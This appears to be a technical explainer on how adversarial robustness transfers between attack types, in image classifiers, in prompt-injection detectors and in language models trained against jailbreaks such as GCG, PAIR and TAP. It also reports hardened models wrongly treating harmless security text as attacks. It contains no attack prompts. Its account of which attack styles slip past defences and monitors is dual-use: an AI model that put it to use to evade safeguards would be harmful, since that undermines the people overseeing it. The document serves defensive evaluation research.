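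When the researchers compressed the fakes, the detectors began to classify them as real. This could have happened because compression destroyed the marks left by the generator, so the researchers also tested real photographs that had never been compressed. A detector trained on images from Midjourney, one of the generators, classified 80.5% of these photographs as real. After light compression it classified 94.8% as real, and after heavy compression all of them. The photographs had no generator marks to destroy, so the detector must have been treating compression as evidence that an image was real.

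Image size was a second shortcut, since each generator produced images of one fixed size while the photographs varied in size. Removing both differences from the training data raised average accuracy across generators by more than 11 percentage points for two detector designs. The format difference can mislead testers even when the detector was not trained on the dataset. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, a 2026 audit, one detector appeared to improve when the images were compressed, because compression initially did less damage to the real photographs, which were already JPEGs.

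Testing on held-out data doesn't expose a shortcut that is also in the held-out data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes that detect injections in the material an AI agent reads. These probes are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only seven numbers, which described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and 0.91 to 0.96 on applications left out of its training. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when they compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation that had no injection.

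When matched harmless examples of this sort were added to the probes' training data, with the same type of classifier, the median share of uninjected moments wrongly flagged fell from 59% to 17% in familiar applications. The usual test gave scores near 1.00 both before and after, so it could not show the improvement.

Hardened models can learn shortcuts too. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested language models trained to resist injections with two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on harmless text containing words typical of attacks. The StruQ model treated 70% to 71% of it as an attack, whatever the context. The SecAlign model made the same mistake on 3.3% to 6.7% of texts with general trigger words but on 45% to 65% of those about security.

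### A worked example with two features

A detector can learn shortcuts even when its training method is sound. The best possible training on one attack family can still produce a detector that is nearly useless on another.

Suppose a detector measures two features of each input. The first is a signature, such as how much the text resembles the output of a particular attack program. The second is a feature that all attacks share to some degree, such as how strongly the text is worded to override the model's instructions. Among harmless inputs, the two features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Attack family A raises the mean of the signature by 4 and the mean of the shared feature by 1. Family B raises only the mean of the shared feature, also by 1. Neither family changes the variances.

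Let x₁ be the signature and x₂ the shared feature. For normal distributions like these, the best way to separate A from harmless inputs is to weight each feature by the amount A shifts it:

score = 4x₁ + x₂

No other score catches more A attacks at any given false-positive rate. Harmless inputs score 0 on average, with a variance of 4² + 1² = 17 and therefore a standard deviation of 4.12. A attacks score 4·4 + 1·1 = 17 on average, which is 4.12 standard deviations above harmless inputs. B attacks score 4·0 + 1·1 = 1 on average, which is only 0.24 standard deviations above.

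Call this distance in standard deviations d, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

detection rate at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33)

The 2.33 is there because 1% of harmless inputs score more than 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. The table gives the results for this detector and two others.

| Detector | Weights (signature, shared) | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | Detection of A | Detection of B |
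|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | (4, 1) | 0.998 | 0.568 | 96.4% | 1.9% |
| Equal weights | (1, 1) | 0.994 | 0.691 | 88.7% | 5.3% |
| Shared feature only | (0, 1) | 0.760 | 0.760 | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The detector that is best for A scores very well on the diagonal but catches hardly any B attacks. The detector that uses only the shared feature catches almost five times as many B attacks, though it does poorly on A. A developer who chose between them by testing on A would always pick the first. Collecting more A attacks would only bring the trained weights closer to (4, 1).

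Choosing by AUROC on A could also mean missing an improvement on B. Moving from the first detector to equal weights lowers AUROC on A by 0.004, a difference most researchers would attribute to noise, and raises it on B by 0.123.

Most of the fall from 96.4% to 1.9% along the row for A, though, is due to B being hard to detect with these features, rather than to unfamiliarity. The shared feature is the only one that B shifts, so the third detector is also the best possible detector for B. Even training on B would raise detection of B only to 9.2%.

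The same numbers show how loose the domain bound can be. Suppose half the inputs are attacks, and the first detector's threshold is halfway between the average harmless score and the average A score. It then mislabels 2.0% of inputs when the attacks are from A and 49.3% when they are from B. For linear detectors, half the divergence is 0.48 and λ is about 0.45, so the bound limits the error on B to about 95%. This is true but unhelpful, since a detector that flagged nothing would be wrong only 50% of the time.

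### Average and worst-case error

A diagonal cell normally averages over attacks in proportion to how often they appear in the test set. This is a sensible summary when inputs arise naturally or by chance, but an attacker can send more of whichever attacks succeed.

In the worked example, if A and B attacks arrive in equal numbers, the detector that is best for A catches 49.1% of them and the detector that uses only the shared feature catches 9.2%. An attacker who can choose between the families will send only B attacks to the first detector, which then catches 1.9%, while the second would still catch 9.2%. So the first detector is much better on average but worse against this attacker, though neither offers much protection in that case.

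With several attacks, the two kinds of error are

average error = mean over attacks of (mean error over inputs)

worst-case error = mean over inputs of (largest error over attacks)

The error rate against an attacker who can use a different attack for each input is at least as high as the error rate in the worst single column. If StAdv fools a classifier on one photograph and a larger pixel change fools it on another, both photographs count as errors. Testers can't calculate this figure from a matrix of percentages alone, so they need to record which attacks worked on which inputs.

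One of the classifiers that Dai and colleagues tested in 2022 was trained against small pixel changes and had a robust accuracy of 47.5% on its training attack. They then widened the attacker's options in four ways, one at a time, and accuracy ranged from 47.5% with recolouring to 4.4% with StAdv, with an average of 26.2%. When the attacker could use all the options, accuracy was 2.5%.

### When is a high diagonal informative?

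A high diagonal score is good evidence about another family when the two families share the features the defence uses. Sharing just any feature isn't enough. In the worked example, A and B share one, but the detector trained on A gives it too little weight for it to help much.

Suppose a family C raises the signature by 4 and leaves the shared feature unchanged. On the detector trained on A, C attacks would average 3.88 standard deviations above harmless inputs, and the detector would catch 94.0% of them at 1% false positives. Its diagonal score of 96.4% therefore predicts its detection rate on C well but its rate on B very poorly. A detector using only the shared feature would catch 1% of C, the same as its false-positive rate.

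If a hardened model is tested on an attack that can only make changes the training attack could also make, its worst-case loss can't be higher than it was under the training attack. The diagonal score is then a floor for the model's robust accuracy under the new attack, provided that the tests found the strongest attacks. In Hou and Liu's grid, one classifier trained on changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range kept 43.1% accuracy at that size and 80.3% at 1/255. The classifier trained at 1/255 had a higher diagonal score, 86.8%, but kept only 20.5% accuracy at 8/255.

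Attacks can also share enough structure that training on a weaker version protects against stronger ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) proves an error bound for a simplified attention model. The bound depends on √(test length) ÷ (training length), where both lengths are those of the adversarial suffix, so doubling the training length would keep the bound about the same against suffixes four times as long. The result covers one kind of suffix attack on a simplified model, so it gives no reason to expect protection against jailbreaks without a suffix.

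A seemingly small change to an attack can stop robustness from transferring. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, in proportion to their resistance to GCG. But when the attacker put the adversarial string at the start of the prompt, the training did not effectively protect models of any size.

Developers can look for the features a defence relies on before they have a new attack family to test it on. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends explanation techniques, which attribute a prediction to individual features. Developers can also check more directly by removing a suspected trace from the test attacks and rerunning the detector. In the worked example, removing the signature from an A attack turns it into a B attack, and detection falls from 96.4% to 1.9%. With real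 attacks, testers also need to confirm that the edited version still works, because a detector need not flag an attack that has become harmless.

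## How far does robustness transfer between attacks on image classifiers?

Training an image classifier against one kind of attack usually gives it some protection against other kinds, but much less than against the kind it was trained on. Past a certain point, stronger training can reduce the protection against other attacks. Image classifiers are well suited to measuring this because testers can set the exact size of each attack and run it anew against every trained model.

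### What the attacks change

Adversarial training solves the following problem, where θ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the image:

minimise over θ: average over images of [largest loss(x + δ, y) over all allowed δ]

The attack finds the most damaging image change δ, and training then adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce the damage. The developers decide which changes are allowed, and the formula does not directly reward the classifier for withstanding any others.

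Most researchers limit the change to an image by its norm, a measure of its size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. An L∞ limit of 4 lets the attacker change every number by up to 4. An L1 limit of 612,000 also lets the attacker change every number by about 4, or instead change 2,400 of them by 255. With an L2 limit of 2,400, the attacker could change every number by about 6, or 88 of them by 255.

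Other attacks alter the image in ways that these norms describe poorly.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|
| Elastic | A smooth warp that shifts pixels short distances |
| JPEG | The frequency values that the JPEG format uses to encode an image |
| Fog | The settings of a program that draws fog over the image |
| Snow | The brightness and direction of snowflakes drawn over the image |
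| Gabor | The direction and other properties of a striped noise pattern laid over the image |

In each attack, a program searches for the settings that best fool the classifier. Kang, Sun and colleagues presented the last four as new attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). Their optimised snowflakes were fainter than random ones but exposed more of the classifier's weaknesses.

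### Why attack strengths must be matched

An L∞ limit of 4 and an elastic limit of 4 measure different things, so comparing results at those limits may only show that one attack was stronger. Kang and colleagues examined this problem with a grid of 32 attacks, covering five types (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic) at six or seven strengths each. They trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran the attacks for more steps in testing than in training so that the tests would not be too easy.

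Two rules set the range of strengths for each type of attack. At the weakest setting, a classifier trained against the attack should be about as accurate as one trained on unaltered images. At the strongest, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy of even a classifier trained against it or alter the images enough to confuse people.

To show what happens without these rules, they removed the weak versions of the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks from the grid, along with the strong versions of the L∞ and L2 attacks. The reduced grid falsely suggested that L1 was a stronger attack than L∞, L2 or JPEG, and that training on other attacks gave almost no protection against elastic attacks. In the full grid, training on other attacks worked well against weak elastic attacks.

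Even when attacks are matched at their weakest and strongest settings, doubling the limit may strengthen one attack more than another. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that did not depend on how the limits were spaced. They found that training against elastic attacks with a limit of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other type. They also found that L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training against L∞ attacks, but higher accuracy against all the others.

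In recent work, unmatched attacks can still make a defence look stronger than it is. For *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small networks to read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, one for each combination of three attacks, five strengths and three random seeds. They trained three more networks without attacks. The table gives average accuracy (%) at the second-highest strength.

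| | No attack | Tested on FGSM | Tested on L2 | Tested on L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 89.3 | 29.6 | 43.0 | 76.6 |
| Trained on FGSM | 90.7 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 86.6 |
| Trained on L2 | 91.6 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 86.5 |
| Trained on L∞ | 90.9 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 82.1 |

The network trained on L∞ has the highest diagonal score, 82.1%, because the L∞ attack is weak. Even the undefended network scores 76.6% against it. Of the three trained networks, the one trained on L∞ does worst under every attack, including L∞.

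The label "L∞" is also misleading here. FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction raises the error. The attack labelled L∞ changes only the most sensitive pixel by the full amount and the others in proportion to their sensitivity. Both stay within the same L∞ limit, but at this strength the average L2 size of the change was 1.33 for FGSM and 0.32 for the attack labelled L∞. The bottom row is therefore evidence about training on a weak attack, not about L∞ training of the kind Kang and colleagues used.

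Ismalej and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the network's internal representation of an image. From the middle attack strength upwards, the representations moved most in the network trained on L∞ attacks, and the researchers conclude that accuracy and internal stability can rank the same defences in opposite ways. For this network, internal stability conflicts with the diagonal score, which is its accuracy on the attack it was trained on. Comparing accuracy down the columns also ranks it last among the trained networks. The researchers acknowledge that setting equal limits on the attacks did not make the tests equally hard, and that their results come from small networks and one-step attacks.

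### Scoring a defence across several strengths

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang and colleagues built strength matching into the score itself. Their framework, ImageNet-UA, starts from the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. For attack A at size ε,

ATA(A, ε) = best accuracy under A at size ε among models trained against A

The training size may differ from ε, since this sometimes gives a better result. ATA estimates how well a specialist can do, and a defence's score on one attack is its accuracy relative to the specialists', over six sizes:

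UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] ÷ [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

UAR stands for unforeseen adversarial robustness. The mean over six attacks gives the overall score:

mUAR = [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)] ÷ 6

L∞ and L2 are left out because developers commonly train on them. The other six attacks are meant to be unfamiliar, so Kang and colleagues advise developers not to train on them.

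A UAR of 50 means that the classifier's average accuracy is half that of the specialists. The specialists average 60.5% over the six L∞ sizes and 74.9% over the six fog sizes, so a UAR of 50 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 30% under L∞ attack and 37% under fog.

They trained 48 models, one for each of eight attacks at each of six strengths. The table shows some of these, along with two models trained on both L∞ and L2 attacks.

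| Training attack and limit | Accuracy with no attack | UAR on L∞ | UAR on L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞, 8 and L2, 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
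| L∞, 16 and L2, 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Raising the L∞ training limit from 4 to 16 lifts the UAR on L∞ from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowers the mUAR on the six unseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only on L∞ would choose the limit of 16 and believe the classifier had become more robust. At a limit of 32, the mUAR is only about one point higher than at a limit of 1.

Kang and colleagues suggest that strong L∞ training fits the classifier so closely to L∞ changes that it handles other changes less well. Another possible cause is the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, since a classifier that makes more mistakes without an attack will usually make more under a weak one. This loss can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on L2 at 2,400 is only 2.3 points more accurate on unaltered images than the model trained on L∞ at 16, but its mUAR is 13.2 points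 higher.

Except on fog, L2 training improved the score on every attack, including some that look nothing like an L2 change. But the transfer is incomplete, since an mUAR of 50.7 is about half the specialists' level. For each attack, the best adversarially trained model in the main grid scored above 80.

Training on more attacks helped surprisingly little. In joint training, the program runs two attacks on each image and trains on the one that causes the larger loss. This took twice as much computing as L2 training and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Other combinations made the model less robust. Training on L1 alone at its second-highest limit gave a UAR of 87 on L1 and 59 on L∞, but adding L∞ attacks with a limit of 8 reduced these to 62 and 44. A trade-off between the two attacks can't fully explain this result, because the joint model was worse on both. The training itself may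 have gone badly.

Some training methods improved robustness without using attacks. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each training image, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and its accuracy on unaltered images from 94.2% to 95.1%. Its UAR rose from 11.9 to 24.7 on snow but stayed at 1.8 on JPEG. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. These networks learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their accuracy without attack is not comparable with the figures in the table. AugMix is attractive because it does not reduce accuracy, but its mUAR is less than half that of L2 training.

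### Must resisting one attack weaken resistance to another?

Joint training may have produced poor results because researchers had not found the right method, or because no classifier can resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, in one simple setting, no classifier can resist both.

Their setting has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the class most of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the class, where η is small. One weak feature barely predicts the class, but the sum of many can predict it very well.

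An L∞ attacker with a limit of 2η can shift every weak feature to the mean of the opposite class, but can't flip the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can barely change the sum of the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem is that, for any classifier,

accuracy under L∞ attack + accuracy under L1 attack ≤ 100%

The proof compares two attacked inputs:

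1. Take an input of class +1 and apply the L∞ attack. Its strong feature still points to +1, and its weak features now point to −1.
2. Take an input of class −1 and apply the L1 attack. Its strong feature now points to +1, and its weak features still point to −1.
3. The two inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped.

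The classifier's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and a stronger attack within the same limits could only lower the total. On average, the classifier can do no better than one that always predicts +1.

Suppose there are 900 weak features with η = 0.1, and the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sum of the weak features then has a mean of 90 in the direction of the class and a standard deviation of 30.

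| Classifier uses | No attack | L∞ attack, limit 0.2 | L1 attack, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Training on one attack favours features that fail against the other, as with the two-feature detector in the previous section, but here no choice of features works for both attacks.

The theorem depends on the limits being large enough to reverse each kind of evidence. If the L∞ limit is halved to 0.1, the attacker can cancel the weak features, so that their sum averages zero, but cannot reverse them. A classifier could then follow the sum when it is above 45 or below −45 and the strong feature otherwise. It would be right about 89% of the time under L∞ attack and 93% under L1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data. The theorem shows that a severe trade-off is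 possible, but experiments are needed to measure its size for real images.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the trade-off was much milder. A classifier trained on L∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attack and 16.4% under L1 attack. One trained on L1 attacks kept 53.4% under L∞ attack and 66.2% under L1 attack, so robustness transferred much better from L1 to L∞ than from L∞ to L1. A third classifier, trained on whichever attack caused the larger loss on each image, kept 65.7% under L∞ attack and 62.5% under L1 attack. When the attacker could pick either attack for each image, it kept 61.1%. That is about five points below 66.2%, the most it could have kept if it had only matched each of the other two classifiers on the attack they were trained on.

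An attacker might also combine attacks, which a matrix with one column for each attack does not test. Tramèr and Boneh trained another CIFAR-10 classifier on both L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could use either, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix weaker versions of the two. On MNIST, mixing lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

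The worst result was on MNIST, which many researchers considered an easy dataset. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, separately and together. The last column of the table gives the accuracy when the attacker can choose the most effective of the three attacks for each image.

| Trained on | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
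| L1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, equally | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| The most damaging of the three | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Joint training was far better than training on a single attack, but its accuracy against all three attacks was only about 50%. A classifier that matched each single-attack model on the attack it was trained on could have reached up to 71.8%.

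Part of the reason is gradient masking. Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the error fastest. When the gradient is masked, it gives no useful direction, even though a small change could still fool the classifier. The attack then fails, and the classifier looks robust.

Almost every MNIST pixel is black (0) or white (1). The classifier trained on L∞ attacks with a limit of 0.3 learned first-layer filters that respond only when a pixel's value passes a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. These filters are a sound defence against the training attack, which can't move a black or white pixel past its nearest threshold. An L1 or L2 attack can cross the threshold by concentrating the change on a few pixels. But the filter's gradient is zero until a black pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD can't use the gradient to find which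 pixels to change.

An L2 attack with PGD left this classifier's accuracy at 78.1%, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's final answers and no gradients, reduced it to 14.0%. The PGD result was already suspect because a classifier trained on L2 attacks scored only 74.7% in the same test. When a defence outperforms a classifier trained on the attack being tested, testers should suspect that the attack is failing to find errors.

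The jointly trained classifiers learned the same thresholds. For the one trained on the most damaging attack, L2 accuracy was 75.7% against PGD and 56.0% against the full set of L2 attacks. Training can't correct errors that its attacks miss, so the low joint score partly reflects a weakness in the training method, as well as any conflict between attacks. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that use no gradients, but these require a lot of computation. Even with ordinary joint training, computation grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

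### Benchmarks with more attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested many more combinations, running nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. The attacks included the three norms, warping, recolouring and changes limited by a measure of visual similarity. No classifier had trained on all of them.

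The benchmark scores each defence by its competitiveness ratio (CR), which compares it with a specialist trained on each attack:

average CR = 100 × mean over attacks of (defence's accuracy ÷ specialist's accuracy)

worst CR = 100 × lowest value of (defence's accuracy ÷ specialist's accuracy)

CR resembles UAR, but it takes the ratio for each attack before averaging, which gives strong attacks more weight. Suppose specialists have 80% accuracy against a weak attack and 2% against a very strong one, while a defence has 60% and 0%. UAR divides the defence's total of 60 by the specialists' total of 82, which gives 73. The CRs for the two attacks are 75 and 0, so the average CR is 37.5 and the worst is 0.

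The highest average CR was 67.76, but the highest worst CR was 3.30. Since the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, even the defence with the highest worst CR was at most 3.3% accurate against some attack, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. That defence was trained on changes limited by visual similarity and was 72.5% accurate on unaltered images. The classifier with the highest average CR was a different one, trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and was 88.9% accurate on unaltered images.

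A worst score depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes, because adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it. Comparing 3.30 with a worst score from a smaller benchmark would therefore be a mistake. The average is less sensitive to the choice of attacks, but it still depends on the mix.

Warping attacks were the hardest to resist. The best classifier on the elastic attack had an average CR of 38.48, and the best on StAdv, another warping attack, had 50.35.

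Dai and colleagues also checked whether ordinary ways of improving a classifier help with unseen attacks. When they trained classifiers on image changes limited by visual similarity, larger networks generally had lower CR than smaller ones. Longer training generally raised the average CR but lowered the worst, because resistance to elastic attacks declined. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average and left the worst about the same. Changes that improve results on one attack, or on average, can therefore leave a defence's weakest result unchanged or make it worse.

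Some later work reports results on fewer attack types. *S2O* (2026), which adds a new term to adversarial training, reports state-of-the-art results against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Multi-attack training normally uses these same attacks, so good results against them are no evidence of resistance to warping or fog.

Papers also combine columns in different ways. *S2O* reports "union accuracy", counting an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all three attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the L∞ and L2 accuracies. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST classifier trained on L∞ alone has a union accuracy of 6.8% by the stricter definition, but its accuracy averaged over the three norms is 38.2%.

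Another approach, proposed by Dai and colleagues in their 2025 paper on evolving adversaries, is to keep training a classifier as new attacks appear. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews research on robustness, describes the aim of such work as adapting to new types of attack rather than only resisting known ones. Testers would need to rerun such a classifier's whole row of the matrix after each update, since training on the new attack could weaken resistance to an old one. They would also need its score on each new attack from before the update, because that score measures how well users are protected until retraining is finished.

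## How far does robustness transfer in language models trained to resist jailbreaks?

A language model trained against one automated jailbreak usually resists others that work in a similar way, but it can stay almost as vulnerable as before to attacks written in ordinary language. Some newer defences transfer better, although most of the unseen attacks in their tests closely resemble the training attacks.

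### How a model learns to resist

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, sort 34 published attacks into seven types.

| Type of attack | Number listed |
|---|---|
| A search guided by the model's gradients or output scores | 9 |
| A human-designed strategy, such as persuasion | 8 |
| Another language model writes and refines the prompt | 6 |
| A conversation that leads up to the request over several turns | 5 |
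| A weakness of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages | 3 |
| Small edits to the text, such as reordering words | 2 |
| Automatic variation of a stock template | 1 |

GCG and AutoDAN belong to the first type and PAIR to the third. These types give a rough idea of how much two attack families differ.

Adversarial training follows the same cycle for language models as for image classifiers, except that the model learns to refuse the attacks instead of labelling them correctly. Developers also train it on ordinary conversations, because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything.

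In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used this cycle to train a model called R2D2 against GCG alone. GCG needs about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model of this size, so they kept and reused a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 steps, they drew eight prompts from the pool, improved each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updated the model. Every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Training took 128 GPU-hours, whereas generating eight prompts from scratch at every step would have taken about 1,300.

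Each adjustment lowers the sum of three terms:

loss = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + ordinary training loss

Here x is an attack prompt, t is the compliant opening that GCG targets, r is a fixed refusal, and p is the probability the model gives to a reply. The first term lowers the probability of t, and the second raises the probability of r. The last term is computed on ordinary conversations.

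### R2D2's row of the matrix

Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 against 15 attacks and against plain harmful requests. The table shows this row of the matrix as a column, with attack success rates in per cent. Zephyr 7B is a similar model without the R2D2 training. The last column shows what Xu and colleagues call the defence success rate, which is the fall in the attack success rate divided by the undefended rate.

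| Attack tested | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5 | 5.5 | 92 |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 62.5 | 4.9 | 92 |
| GCG, transferred from other models | 61.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| PEZ | 62.5 | 2.9 | 95 |
| GBDA | 62.8 | 0.2 | 99.7 |
| UAT | 62.3 | 0.0 | 100 |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5 | 5.5 | 91 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 77 |
| Zero-Shot | 60.0 | 7.2 | 88 |
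| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0 | 43.5 | 30 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 18 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9 |
| TAP, transferred from other models | 69.3 | 54.3 | 22 |
| PAP | 32.9 | 24.3 | 26 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 79 |
| Plain harmful requests | 65.8 | 14.2 | 78 |

The first seven attacks use gradients to search for a string of text, and R2D2 blocks at least 91% of the successes each had against Zephyr. TAP, like PAIR, uses another language model to write and refine prompts, and R2D2 barely reduces TAP's success.

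The contrast is even sharper on the benchmark's standard requests, which exclude copyright requests and requests with background text. GCG never succeeded against R2D2 on these, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. GCG succeeded on 21% of requests with background text, so even the diagonal score depended on the kind of request.

Some of the apparent transfer may be a general increase in refusals. Zephyr complied with 65.8% of plain harmful requests, so most of these attacks added little or nothing to its compliance. R2D2 training cut that figure to 14.2%. A model that refuses more often would do better against weak attacks even if it had learned nothing about them.

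PEZ and GBDA look like weak attacks. Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model that complied with under 1% of plain harmful requests, complied 32.5% of the time under GCG but less than 2% of the time under PEZ and GBDA. R2D2's low attack success rates on these two, 2.9% and 0.2%, are therefore much less impressive than its rate on GCG.

### Variants of a familiar attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence could adapt after its operators had seen one example of a new attack. For each of six jailbreak strategies, a language model used the example to generate 1,000 similar attempts aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then used these attempts to adapt five defences. Four filter prompts before the main model answers, and the fifth adds protective text to the prompt, so none retrains the main model.

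Each defence was tested on new attacks that used the same six strategies as the training attacks, and on attacks that used altered versions of those strategies, such as a different encoding or a different writing task to hide the request. The training attacks and the two test sets used different harmful requests.

The best defence was a language-model filter fine-tuned on the generated attacks. On average, it reduced attack success by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that its refusal rate stayed the same as before the adaptation, so these reductions did not come from blocking more inputs indiscriminately.

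The altered attacks are still about 16 times as likely to get through, relative to their original success. But the drop from 99.6% to 93.6% is far smaller than R2D2's drop from 92% on GCG to 18% on PAIR, because each altered attack keeps most of its original strategy. For example, an attack that wraps a request in a story about programming has a lot in common with one that wraps it in a plain paragraph. The filter had also trained on examples of all six strategies, whereas R2D2's training included nothing like PAIR.

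The 93.6% therefore measures how well an operator can block variations on a known strategy. To estimate performance on a new strategy, the researchers would need a leave-one-family-out test.

### A recent case of good transfer

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer. Its defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. It picks 20% of the heads and strengthens or weakens each one by multiplying its output by a number that depends on the text. Training chooses the heads and the multipliers together, using harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with the model's usual answers.

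Half of the training examples were harmless. The harmful prompts came in equal numbers from plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG. The researchers tested the defence on these three and on six other attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the defended model rejected, so higher is better. The model is OpenChat-3.5, which was the weakest of the five tested models without the defence.

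| Attack tested | In training? | Undefended | 30 training examples | 120 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Yes | 68.5 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Yes | 48.9 | 74.0 | 94.5 |
| GCG | Yes | 35.3 | 94.9 | 98.7 |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | No | 28.1 | 90.6 | 97.0 |
| PEZ | No | 52.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |
| UAT | No | 45.5 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| AutoPrompt | No | 35.3 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
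| GBDA | No | 44.7 | 94.5 | 99.1 |
| PAIR | No | 30.2 | 82.1 | 92.3 |

With 30 examples, only five of which were GCG prompts, OpenChat went from rejecting 30.2% of PAIR attacks to 82.1%. R2D2 did not come close to this improvement.

PAIR is the only unseen attack that differs much from the training attacks. The other five, one of which is a version of GCG, all use gradients to search for a string of text, as GCG does. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the test adds one new type of attack to those in training. It includes no attacks that build up over several turns or exploit weaknesses in particular languages.

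OpenChat is also a harder test than some of the other models. Llama-3.1, without any defence, rejected 94.5% of plain harmful requests, 95.3% of PEZ attacks and 97.4% of UAT attacks. On Llama-3.1, these two unseen attacks were no more successful than plain requests, so a high score against them is little evidence that a defence transfers.

### The diagonal hidden in a benchmark average

The average of the nine scores in the 30-example column is 91.6%. Obidov and colleagues report averages of this kind as their main result, with 96.6% across all five models. They state that six of the nine attacks are unseen, but the average also includes the three that the defence trained on, so it mixes diagonal and off-diagonal results.

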